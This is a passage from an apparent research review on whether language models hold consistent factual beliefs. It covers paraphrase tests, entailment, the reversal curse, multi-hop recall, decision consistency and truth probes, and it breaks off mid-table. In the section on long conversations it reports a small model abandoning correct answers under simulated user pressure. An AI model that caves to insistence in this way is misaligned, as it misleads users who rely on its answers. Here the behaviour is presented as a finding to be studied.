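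GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly under at least one wording, but only 25.0% under every wording. Larger models were generally more consistent. Letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length before answering also reduced mismatches on average across the four benchmarks, though on SimpleQA it increased them for four of the six model sizes.

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to reword questions so that another model would answer them wrongly, while keeping their meaning. It used only questions that the tested model had first answered correctly. GPT-5 got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 12% to 26% of these questions, depending on the dataset and on which model wrote the paraphrases. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the range was 71% to 87%. Ordinary users would see fewer failures, since the small models were rewarded for writing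 paraphrases that caused them.

A model that knows an answer but fails to give it under some wordings might do better if it first rewords the question. Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then answer it. Six gave more correct answers, while GPT-4o fell from 20.9% to 18.4%. The largest gain was 3.1 points, for GPT-3.5, which rose from 9.2% to 12.3%. But its wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. Paraphrasing seems to have increased how often GPT-3.5 attempted an answer more than it improved its recall.

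### Long answers and long conversations

The answer to a reworded question is still one short answer. Facts often come up in the middle of a longer task, and a model's belief about a fact should have the same content there.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether models give the same answers when asked for facts separately and together. Its benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from Wikipedia, each with five short questions and one long request for the same five facts. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions.

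For nearly every model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts. Two unrelated sets of answers, each 40% accurate, would do this on 52% of the facts, so accuracy in one format is related to accuracy in the other, but far from perfectly. Every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both. When only one answer was right, it was usually the short one.

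Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that keeping track of several requests makes retrieval worse, though the later questions may have been harder. Errors also clustered, and after three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time. Some of this clustering may reflect the topic, since a model that knows little about an obscure subject will miss several facts about it.

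Earlier conversation can have a larger effect. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) began with 1,500 factual questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in two wordings, which left 313 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. A simulated user then contradicted the model, insisted on a particular false answer and appealed to authority. The model accepted the false answer for 300 of the 313 questions.

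In a follow-up, they took 46 conversations in which Llama had given in and asked the original question again, changing only the conversation that came before it:

| Conversation before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the pressure and the model's false answer | 16 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
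| Nothing | 41 |

The weights did not change, so the model still had whatever produced the correct answer, and the false answer depended on the conversation. If each conversation is its own agent, as Goldstein suggests, then perhaps the agent in that conversation did change its mind. A simulator would behave similarly, because a speaker who has just conceded a point usually stands by the concession. For Qwen and DeepSeek models, however, the corresponding differences were too small to rule out chance.

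The wording of the user's pressure mattered more than the wording of the final question. Compared with a standard script, twelve alternative scripts changed how often Qwen 3.5 4B accepted a falsehood by between −22 and +8 percentage points. In 47 conversations where Llama had given in after milder disagreement, it answered the final question correctly in 24 with the original wording and in 29 with a new wording, a difference that could easily be chance.

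### Three explanations of a mismatch

Suppose a model answers "French" when asked for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and "Italian" when asked which language she learned first. The model may have no belief about this, and may be guessing or producing a separate association for each wording. It may believe that her first language was French but fail to retrieve the fact under the second wording. Or it may have a single belief held with little confidence, with "French" at 52% and "Italian" at 48%, so that a shift of a few points reverses the answer.

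**Retrieval failure.** The best evidence for this explanation comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between encoding a fact and knowing it:

$$\text{encodes } f: \ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f: \ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Here $g(q)$ is the fraction of a model's answers to $q$ that are correct. $E_f$ contains two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, and the model needs to pass only one. $Q_f$ contains four questions without that text, and the model must pass all four. Two ask about the fact in the same direction as the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two ask in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

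The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When models built for reasoning thought before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't encoded. These questions need no chain of deductions, so the reasoning probably helped the models find facts they had already stored.

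Encoding a fact is only weak evidence of believing it, though. A model that can finish a passage only after seeing the hundred or so words before it may have memorized the passage, as the patchwork view predicts. Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. They compared the overall distributions of scores for two styles of question, which can match even when individual answers change, as in the example with 80% accuracy, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the mismatch rates above. The models' failures were concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions.

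Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer, such as "Trinity" for "Trinity College", and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The cue narrows down the answer, so some corrections may have been lucky guesses. But the models continued a correct opening more confidently than an equally likely wrong opening of the same type, which suggests that they recognized some answers they had failed to produce.

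A model may answer one paraphrase correctly without having any belief about the fact. Faghih and colleagues treat one correct paraphrase as evidence that a model has the knowledge, because lucky guesses are very rare in open-ended answers. But lucky guesses can be common when there are few plausible answers. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right under each wording, and the guesses are independent, it has a $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%, chance of getting at least one of nine wordings right. Someone who knows only that Darrieux was a European film star could have a better than 10% chance of guessing her mother tongue.

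An answer that changes under rewording may reflect weak credence, since answers change more often when a model is nearly undecided. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that, in six models given altered French-language inputs, correct answers most often became wrong when the two likeliest answers had started with similar probabilities. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that, in a model that answers questions about medical images, uncertainty about an answer predicted whether it would change under rewording. In about 82% of pairs of one answer that changed and one that didn't, the model was less certain of the one that changed. But a model that is guessing is also uncertain, so a narrow margin under one wording doesn't establish a stable weak credence.

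Researchers could tell the explanations apart by using the formula from Hofweber and colleagues to measure the model's credence in the same claim under many wordings. Values such as 0.53, 0.49 and 0.51 would suggest one weak credence, especially if further wordings gave similar values. Values such as 0.95, 0.94 and 0.10 would rule out a single weak credence, leaving a retrieval failure or separate associations as possible explanations.

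The next step would be to let the model reason about the wording that failed, without hinting at the answer. If the model has the belief but failed to retrieve it, it should usually answer "French" with high confidence and then use that answer in related questions. If the wordings trigger separate associations, the model may keep answering "Italian" with equal confidence, or its answer may depend on how it phrases the question in its reasoning. If it was guessing, its answers should vary when researchers repeat the test. Some cases will stay unclear, because someone who thinks the model has the belief can always propose that a better prompt would have retrieved it.

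The reason a model's answers change with the wording also affects what an edit can do. If the model has no belief about Darrieux's mother tongue, there is nothing to revise. If its credence in "French" is weak, a tiny change to the weights can make "English" more likely than "French" and count as a success on CounterFact. If the model believes the fact but can't always retrieve it, an edit might change the answer under the easy wordings, but the model might still answer "French" when it reasons for longer. Researchers could avoid some of this confusion by editing only facts that the unedited model gives correctly and confidently under many wordings.

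### What consistency leaves open

A model can be perfectly consistent without having learned any individual facts. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues scored a program that always gives the most common answer for each relation, and it was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. BERT-large wrongly attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under three different wordings.

Training can raise consistency without adding knowledge. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching answers and left out its usual word-prediction training, its consistency on the test relations rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. Yu and colleagues got a better result by training Qwen3-8B on paraphrased questions. The percentage of factual questions from SimpleQuestions that it answered correctly under every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the percentage it answered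 correctly under at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The training may have connected more wordings to an internal state the model already had, or the model may have learned the right response to each kind of wording separately. The scores fit both explanations, and distinguishing them would require measuring the model's internal states.

A model can give correct and consistent answers without having stored the fact. "Danielle Darrieux" looks like a French name, so a model trained on no text about her could still answer "French" under every wording. A test using people whose names suggest the wrong language would detect this shortcut, but it would miss a model that has learned to link a name to a language and can do nothing else with the fact, because every rewording has the same answer.

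## Whether a model's answers fit together across entailment and decisions

Entailment is a stricter test than rewording because the right answers differ from one question to the next. If Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was French, it was a Romance language, and anyone who says she grew up speaking only English is wrong. A memorized link between her name and the word "French" doesn't supply these answers. A model has entailment consistency if its answers agree with what its other answers imply.

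Entailment also limits credences. If Darrieux's mother tongue was French, it was a Romance language, so a coherent thinker must be at least as confident that it was a Romance language as that it was French. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in "French" and 0.6 in "a Romance language", its credences are incoherent, whatever her mother tongue actually was.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret in an entailment test than in a paraphrase test. The model may have no belief about Darrieux, it may lack the information that French is a Romance language, or it may have both and fail to combine them. A right answer can also mislead, because the implied fact may have appeared in the training text. Good tests check each fact separately and try to exclude conclusions the model could have memorized.

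### An early test on small models

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested entailment in models with about 100 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of GPT-2 XL. (The 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues is a revised version of this one.) They trained one model, RoBERTa-base, to judge statements true or false, and another, BART-base, to answer questions. They treated belief as a matter of degree and ran four kinds of test:

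| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" | Same answer for 69.5% of pairs in one dataset and 25.8% in another |
| Entailment | A viper is a vertebrate, so it has a brain | Correct 85.6% of the time when the model accepted the premise |
| Contrapositive | A viper has no brain, so it isn't a vertebrate | The model rejected the premise in 16.5% of the cases where it got the conclusion wrong |
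| Independence | Changing the answer about Mary Good's awards shouldn't change the answer about her university | 41% to 48% of such answers stayed the same after an update |

The model could have earned its good entailment score by learning separately that vipers are vertebrates and that they have brains. The contrapositive test is more informative because it starts from the model's mistakes. A model that denies that vipers have brains, and reasons from this, should also deny that they are vertebrates, but in such cases the model usually didn't.

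Part of that low score is unavoidable because the premises were true, and a model that accepts nearly all of them will seldom reject one, whatever it says about the conclusion. The published rates imply that the model rejected roughly 6% of premises overall, so its answers to premise and conclusion were somewhat related. This could reflect weak inference, or the model may have known little about certain animals and made several mistakes about each.

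Hase and colleagues also looked for connections among 10,444 true-or-false claims. For each claim, they changed the model's answer and recorded which other answers changed. In the resulting "belief graph", an arrow runs from each claim to every claim it affected. The graph had 1.88 million arrows, about 180 per claim, and the researchers found no clear reason for the individual links they inspected. When changing claim A changed B, and changing B changed C, changing A changed C only 67% of the time. These results fit poorly with a well-organized set of beliefs, but they also depend on the updating method. An imprecise change to the weights can disturb unrelated answers even if they were separate in the original model.

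Their own updating method used a second neural network, called a learned optimizer, to compute the weight changes needed for a new answer. They trained this network to make the model give the new answer under several wordings and, in some versions, get implied statements right, while leaving other answers unchanged. Training also included sequences of ten updates. After ten updates on one question-answering dataset, the model gave 87.6% of the new answers, compared with 82.7% with ordinary training and 0.1% with an older learned optimizer. For single updates, ordinary training usually did as well or better.

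The updates made the models' answers much more consistent across paraphrases. Among questions the model had first answered wrongly, agreement rose from 61% to 95% in one dataset and from 25% to 85% in the other. In the second dataset, agreement averaged 77% after the update even when the model had originally answered every paraphrase of a question differently. In such cases the update at most created a belief rather than revising one, because the model had no consistent answer to revise.

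The method was also slightly better at implanting a plausible alternative than at correcting an error. It succeeded 97.4% of the time when the new answer came from the model's own list of likely answers, and 94.5% of the time when it had to replace a mistake with the truth. The gap may exist because the model already gave the listed answers some probability.

### Facts that work in one direction

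Some implications follow from a single fact. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the other.

Researchers trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description always came first. The training data also included facts stated in both orders, so the model could have learned that such sentences are reversible.

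| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-3 gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. A model with a weak belief might have made the correct name a little more probable, even if it failed to give it. Neither more paraphrases nor larger models helped.

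GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4's developers may have trained it not to reveal personal information, which would lower the second figure, but the Llama-1 models had no such training and also did much worse at naming the celebrity from the parent. This is probably because text about a celebrity such as Tom Cruise mentions his mother far more often than text about his mother mentions him.

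Some sentences have no useful reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is valid only if the task uses the correct inverse relation. "Whose mother tongue was French?" has millions of correct answers, so a model that doesn't reply "Danielle Darrieux" hasn't failed.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models learn. A training step on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that B becomes more likely after A. That step does not reward the model for predicting A from B later. People also find memorized sequences harder to recite backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as this one.

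A fact-level belief should govern a model's answers wherever the fact matters. A defender of such beliefs can say that the model has a single state about Pfeiffer and Cruise that only Cruise's name activates. This is possible, but that state would govern the model's answers only when the question starts from Cruise.

Several kinds of training reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact. Other researchers hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether this method gives the model one representation of the fact or adds another association.

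Coda-Forno and colleagues trained BERT-Large and Gemma-3 4B by hiding words in this way. BERT-Large correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0%. But when training never required a model to predict the first name in a fact, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0%. The activations for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, and a simple classifier often couldn't tell such a pair from two different facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably stored the two directions as separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated connection that their classifier would miss. If they are right, a model can pass the reversal test by storing one association for each direction, as the patchwork view predicts.

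### Combining two facts

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts, that Steven Spielberg directed the film and that he was born in 1946. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Spielberg is the bridge between the hops. A model that answers immediately has to find the bridge and use it without first writing "Spielberg".

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, could combine facts from memory with reasoning switched off. It used only chains of facts that the model could recall correctly one at a time. The models combined two facts 37% to 64% of the time, and four facts no more than 12% of the time.

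Models' ability to combine two facts from memory depends heavily on the kind of intermediate answer that links them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. So models can do some real inference from memory, but they can't always combine facts that they can recall separately.

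Models are worse at combining newly learned facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained several models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, training also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. The models learned the individual facts in the other 243 pairs, but did no better than chance on the two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately.

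The result improved when one of the facts came from the model's original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B which real programming language each invented person liked best, then asked who created that person's favorite language. Across many datasets of this kind, the model answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. It also did better than chance when both facts were invented but had appeared in the same training document, though it may have learned a direct link from the first item to the last.

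Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has to use the bridge as both an output and an input. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to output "Hay". To find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the internal state that produces the word may not work for looking up facts about her. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in small transformers trained from scratch. The lower layers identified the bridge correctly, but the upper layers could look up a fact about it only if that fact had already served as the second hop in a training example. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights, so that the same weights handled both hops, the models could also use facts that had not served as a second hop in training.

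#### A fact the model can state but not use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this explanation on edited facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Suppose we teach a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, then ask who her country's head of state is. After ordinary further training on the new fact, the models could state it 97% to 100% of the time, but they answered only 30% of two-hop questions like this one correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with the original facts. Some wrong answers fitted her old country, and others repeated "Japan".

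Shi located the problem by looking at the model's state at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, this state was usually still closer to the state for her old country than to the one for Japan. When Shi replaced it with the model's state for Japan in a neutral sentence, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. The model could still do the second step, but training had given it the wrong state to start from.

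Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, keeps the usual training on the new fact and adds two requirements. The model's state for "her country of citizenship" must match its state when it reads about Japan, and the corresponding states for other people must not change. With LEGIBLE, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, a higher share than with their original facts. Training on practice reasoning questions, as the earlier method CaKE does, gave 27% to 34%.

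These results are evidence against drawing broad conclusions from an edit's success or failure. After ordinary training, the new fact behaves much as the patchwork view predicts, because the model has learned a word to say after certain prompts. LEGIBLE gets closer to changing a state that other computations use, and it works about as well for descriptions of the bridge that never appeared in training. But after LEGIBLE edits to Qwen2.5-7B, about a third of the model's correct answers about other subjects with the same relation became wrong. The unedited models also combined their original facts only about half the time, so an edit that matched their ordinary knowledge would still leave many implications unchanged.

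### What written reasoning repairs

Most of the two-hop failures above occurred when the model had to answer immediately. If it can write "Russ is married to Hay" first, it can read "Hay" back as part of the text and look up her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues found that models did well on the same two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Facts that a user supplies in the prompt have a similar advantage:

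| Task, without written reasoning | Fact or facts in the prompt | Fact or facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an "A is B" statement | GPT-4 could do this reliably | GPT-3 almost never could, for facts it had just learned |
| Combine two facts | 100% for all three models | 37% to 64% |
| Combine four facts | 81% for Kimi | 12% at most |

The first row comes from Berglund and colleagues. The other two come from Detkov and colleagues, who gave the people and things in the prompt invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The models can evidently draw these inferences, but they can't reliably access the facts they need.

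Written reasoning can't always provide that access. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can't write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" without first retrieving his name. It could list famous actors and recall each one's mother, but this works only if the list includes Tom Cruise. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered many facts that models couldn't recall directly, which suggests that such searches sometimes succeed.

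How much this matters depends on the account of belief. A dispositionalist can count what a model does after reasoning briefly, as we would for a person who needs a second to work out where Russ's wife was born. By that standard, models that reason before answering have more coherent beliefs than their immediate answers suggest. But a model has to identify a fact as relevant before it can write it down. A request to plan a biographer's trip to Darrieux's archive doesn't mention her mother tongue, for example, so the model may never bring up that fact and therefore never use it.

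### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder study consistency through decisions. A belief should affect what an agent chooses as well as what it says. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain should give a similar figure when asked, take an umbrella if that is little trouble, and accept a bet on rain at good enough odds.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with two possible outcomes. For every case, each model gave three probability judgments and made 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Some decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that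 either won two points or lost one. A model that maximizes its expected score should make the same choice in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, their formula is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $a_j = 1$ means that the model acts, and $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at a probability of one half and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The number $z$ belongs to the case, while $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the question and stay the same for every case. $\beta_j$ is always positive, so a higher $z$ always makes the action more likely. The larger it is, the more sharply the model switches from not acting to acting. Together with $\beta_j$, $\alpha_j$ sets the point where the switch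 happens.

If a decision has a threshold of one third and $\beta_j = 4$, then $\alpha_j$ is about 2.77. A model with $z = 0.5$ for a patient would order the test 94% of the time. That rate would fall to 50% at $z = 1/3$ and 6% at $z = 0.2$.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on one set of cases. In new cases, they estimated $z$ from the model's probability judgments and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often the predictions put cases in the right order, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case gave no detectable improvement.

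For the best models, the formula also worked on types of decision and domains it hadn't been fitted to. These models' stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers combined, and accounted for more than 90% of the formula's predictive success. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was worded as a bet. This effect was largely absent from the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail.

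On an interpretationist view, these results are good evidence for belief. A skeptic could reply that all 16 prompts contain the same patient record. If the record shows severe diabetes, a model might produce a high probability and a decision to test separately, and the two would still agree. In a further experiment that partly answers this objection, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. So something besides the record contributed to the agreement, though it may have been the text the model had just written.

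### Cases in the prompt and facts in the weights

The strongest models behave as if they had one degree of belief about a patient, while large models that know two facts often can't combine them. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differ in two important ways.

Smolin and Wilder's cases are uncertain, and the prompt gives all their details. The models draw on medical knowledge from their weights but don't have to recall anything about the particular patient. The reversal and two-hop failures occur when the relevant fact is in the weights. When researchers put the facts in the prompt, models can reverse them and combine short chains of them, so the two sets of results agree on this point.

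The 16 outputs also concern the same proposition. Whether to bet that a patient has kidney disease depends on how likely the disease is and on no other fact about the patient. This test is harder than paraphrase because the model has to turn a probability into a choice, but it is easier than entailment, which usually involves a new proposition. A model could pass by betting sensibly on "French" as Darrieux's mother tongue and still fail to say that her mother tongue was a Romance language.

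The same model might have a coherent belief about a patient whose record it has just read and a set of disconnected associations about a French actress. So Smolin and Wilder's results don't show that a model has one state for each fact in its weights, nor does the reversal curse show that models have no beliefs at all.

Researchers could apply the 16-output method to stored facts. They could choose several hundred lesser-known actors, so that the model's confidence varied, and test it on each one's mother tongue with a direct question, a true-or-false judgment, a bet, and a decision about whether to hire a translator for the actor's letters. If one number per actor predicted all these responses, that would be evidence that the model holds beliefs about individual facts. Repeating the test after an edit would show whether the number had changed. If the direct answer changed to "English" but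 the model still chose to hire a French translator, no single number would predict both responses.

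## Whether the model's internal states represent a fact consistently

If a model represents Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue with a single internal state, that state should appear in its activations whenever the fact matters. The model's answers alone can't show whether this happens, so some researchers look for a pattern in the activations that marks statements as true. Others compare the activations for one fact across differently worded questions.

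### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". They run each statement through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. Then they fit a simple classifier, such as logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

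Here $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ holds one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant $b$. Training picks $w$ and $b$ so that true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because the probability depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

The probe then classifies statements that were not in its training data. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, uses 80% of its statements for training and 20% for testing, and reports the highest accuracy in the middle layers. A harder test trains the probe on one subject, such as cities, and tests it on another, such as medicines. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes similar, earlier probes for what is true in the situation a text presents, such as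 whether a chest contains a key.

A model trained only to predict text could still benefit from tracking truth, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes this idea in a simplified network. After a true sentence, the network gives the stored answer to the next question a clearly higher probability than the alternatives, but this difference disappears after a false sentence.

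### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that a classifier can recover the truth of a statement from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information to produce its answers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with several kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction. Training one probe on all the datasets together produced a direction that separated true from false in each dataset with at least 85% accuracy. They then shifted a smaller Llama model's internal states along truth directions while it answered factual questions. They measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type.

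Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The general direction, which decoded truth most widely, lowered the difference by 0.07, making the answers slightly worse. These effects are small, and the general direction also reflected data about flattering the user, which may explain the decrease. But the result shows why Herrmann and Levinstein require evidence that the model uses a state, as well as accuracy, before they call the state a belief.

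A truth probe also provides little evidence about whether a model uses the same internal state whenever a fact comes up. The probe might classify both "Darrieux's mother tongue was French" and "Darrieux grew up speaking French" as true, even if the model relied on unrelated associations for the two sentences. Testing for a common state requires tracking how the model represents the same fact across different questions.

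### How far a fact moves when the question changes

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this in 16 models. Their benchmark has 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems) and 76,766 queries. Each item has an original question and versions that change the wording, format, surrounding text or language but keep the answer. One item is about the native language of the writer Aagje Deken, which was Dutch.

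The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of each question, just before it began to answer, and averaged them for each type of question. Asking in another language moves the activations for every fact in a similar way. They estimated this common movement from other items and removed it, which eliminated 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared movement. What remained was specific to the fact. They divided it by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind, such as the native languages of two people, to get $d$. Latent state stability (LSS) is

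$$\text{LSS} = \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

where $d$ is the median over the types of question, averaged over the last quarter of the model's layers. A fact that doesn't move has $d = 0$ and an LSS of 1. A fact that moves as far as the usual distance between two different facts has $d = 1$ and an LSS of 0.5.

Qwen2.5-7B's average LSS on facts was 0.407, which gives a $d$ of roughly 1.5 ($1/0.407 - 1$). This is approximate because 0.407 is an average of many scores. When the question changed, the model's representation of a typical fact moved about one and a half times the usual distance between two different facts.

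That result seems to count against a single state but doesn't rule one out, because the measure covers thousands of activations at once. The model might represent Deken's language in a small part of them that hardly changes, while the rest vary with the wording. The scores also depend on the method. When Shi and colleagues used the raw activations instead of first converting them to a common form, the new ranking of the 16 models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

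The second measure, knowledge topology stability (KTS), compares the arrangement of facts instead of their positions. For example, under the original questions, the activations for Darrieux might be closer to those for another French speaker than to those for Deken. KTS is high if such orderings stay the same when the questions change. It is a rank correlation between the distances before and after the change, so 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no relationship. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.848 on facts, so the arrangement mostly stayed the same even though the activations for individual facts moved a long way. KTS describes a whole group, such as all the native-language facts, so it can't establish that any one fact has a stable state.

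#### Stability and correct answers

Shi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to keep answering correctly about facts with high stability scores. They took items the model had answered correctly in their original form and tested it on another type of question, which they had left out when calculating stability. It answered 83.8% correctly for items with high LSS and 66.3% for items with low LSS. For KTS, the figures were 90.1% and 65.8%, though some groups of facts may be easier than others.

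The association doesn't show that stability causes correct answers. A fact that appears often in the training text might have a stable representation and also be easy to recall. Much of the information that predicted failures was also available from the model's outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor that used only output features ranked the failure as more likely to fail in 71.5% of pairs of one failure and one success. Adding LSS and KTS raised this to 73.3%.

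Larger models were usually more accurate, but their representations were not always more stable:

| Model | Accuracy on facts | LSS on facts | Implied $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.5% | 0.445 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.6% | 0.394 | 1.54 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 86.5% | 0.562 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.3% | 0.440 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9% | 0.576 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.5% | 0.638 | 0.57 |

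Shi and colleagues also checked whether the activations they measured affect the answer. They gave a model one of the altered questions and replaced its activations at the last token with those from the original question about the same fact. Doing this in the last quarter of the layers recovered the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the activations came from a different fact of the same kind.

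Unlike an ordinary probe, this provides evidence that the model uses the activations. But so late in the computation, they may contain little more than the word the model is about to write. If researchers transplant activations that lead to "French", the model will write "French" whether or not they contain anything else about Darrieux. To count as a belief about the fact, a state would also have to affect answers to different questions, such as whether she needed an interpreter in London.

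### Whether a belief survives alongside others

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures a different kind of stability, which depends on what else the model finds plausible. Suppose a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile than its belief about Paris, because it conflicts with a claim the model hasn't ruled out.

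The study tested 12 models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Its probe classifies each statement as true, false or neither. The statements in the "neither" class use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A statement counts as a belief if the probe classifies it as true, and as a disbelief if the probe classifies it as false.

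The graded belief stability of a belief $P$ is the share of the other statements the model doesn't disbelieve that leave $P$ above a threshold:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of truth that the probe assigns to any of the model's beliefs in that domain. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers give the model a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$" and apply a second probe trained on such sentences.

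Imagine that $t$ is 0.5 and that there are only four other statements:

| Added statement $x$ | Probability of "Oslo is in Norway" given $x$ |
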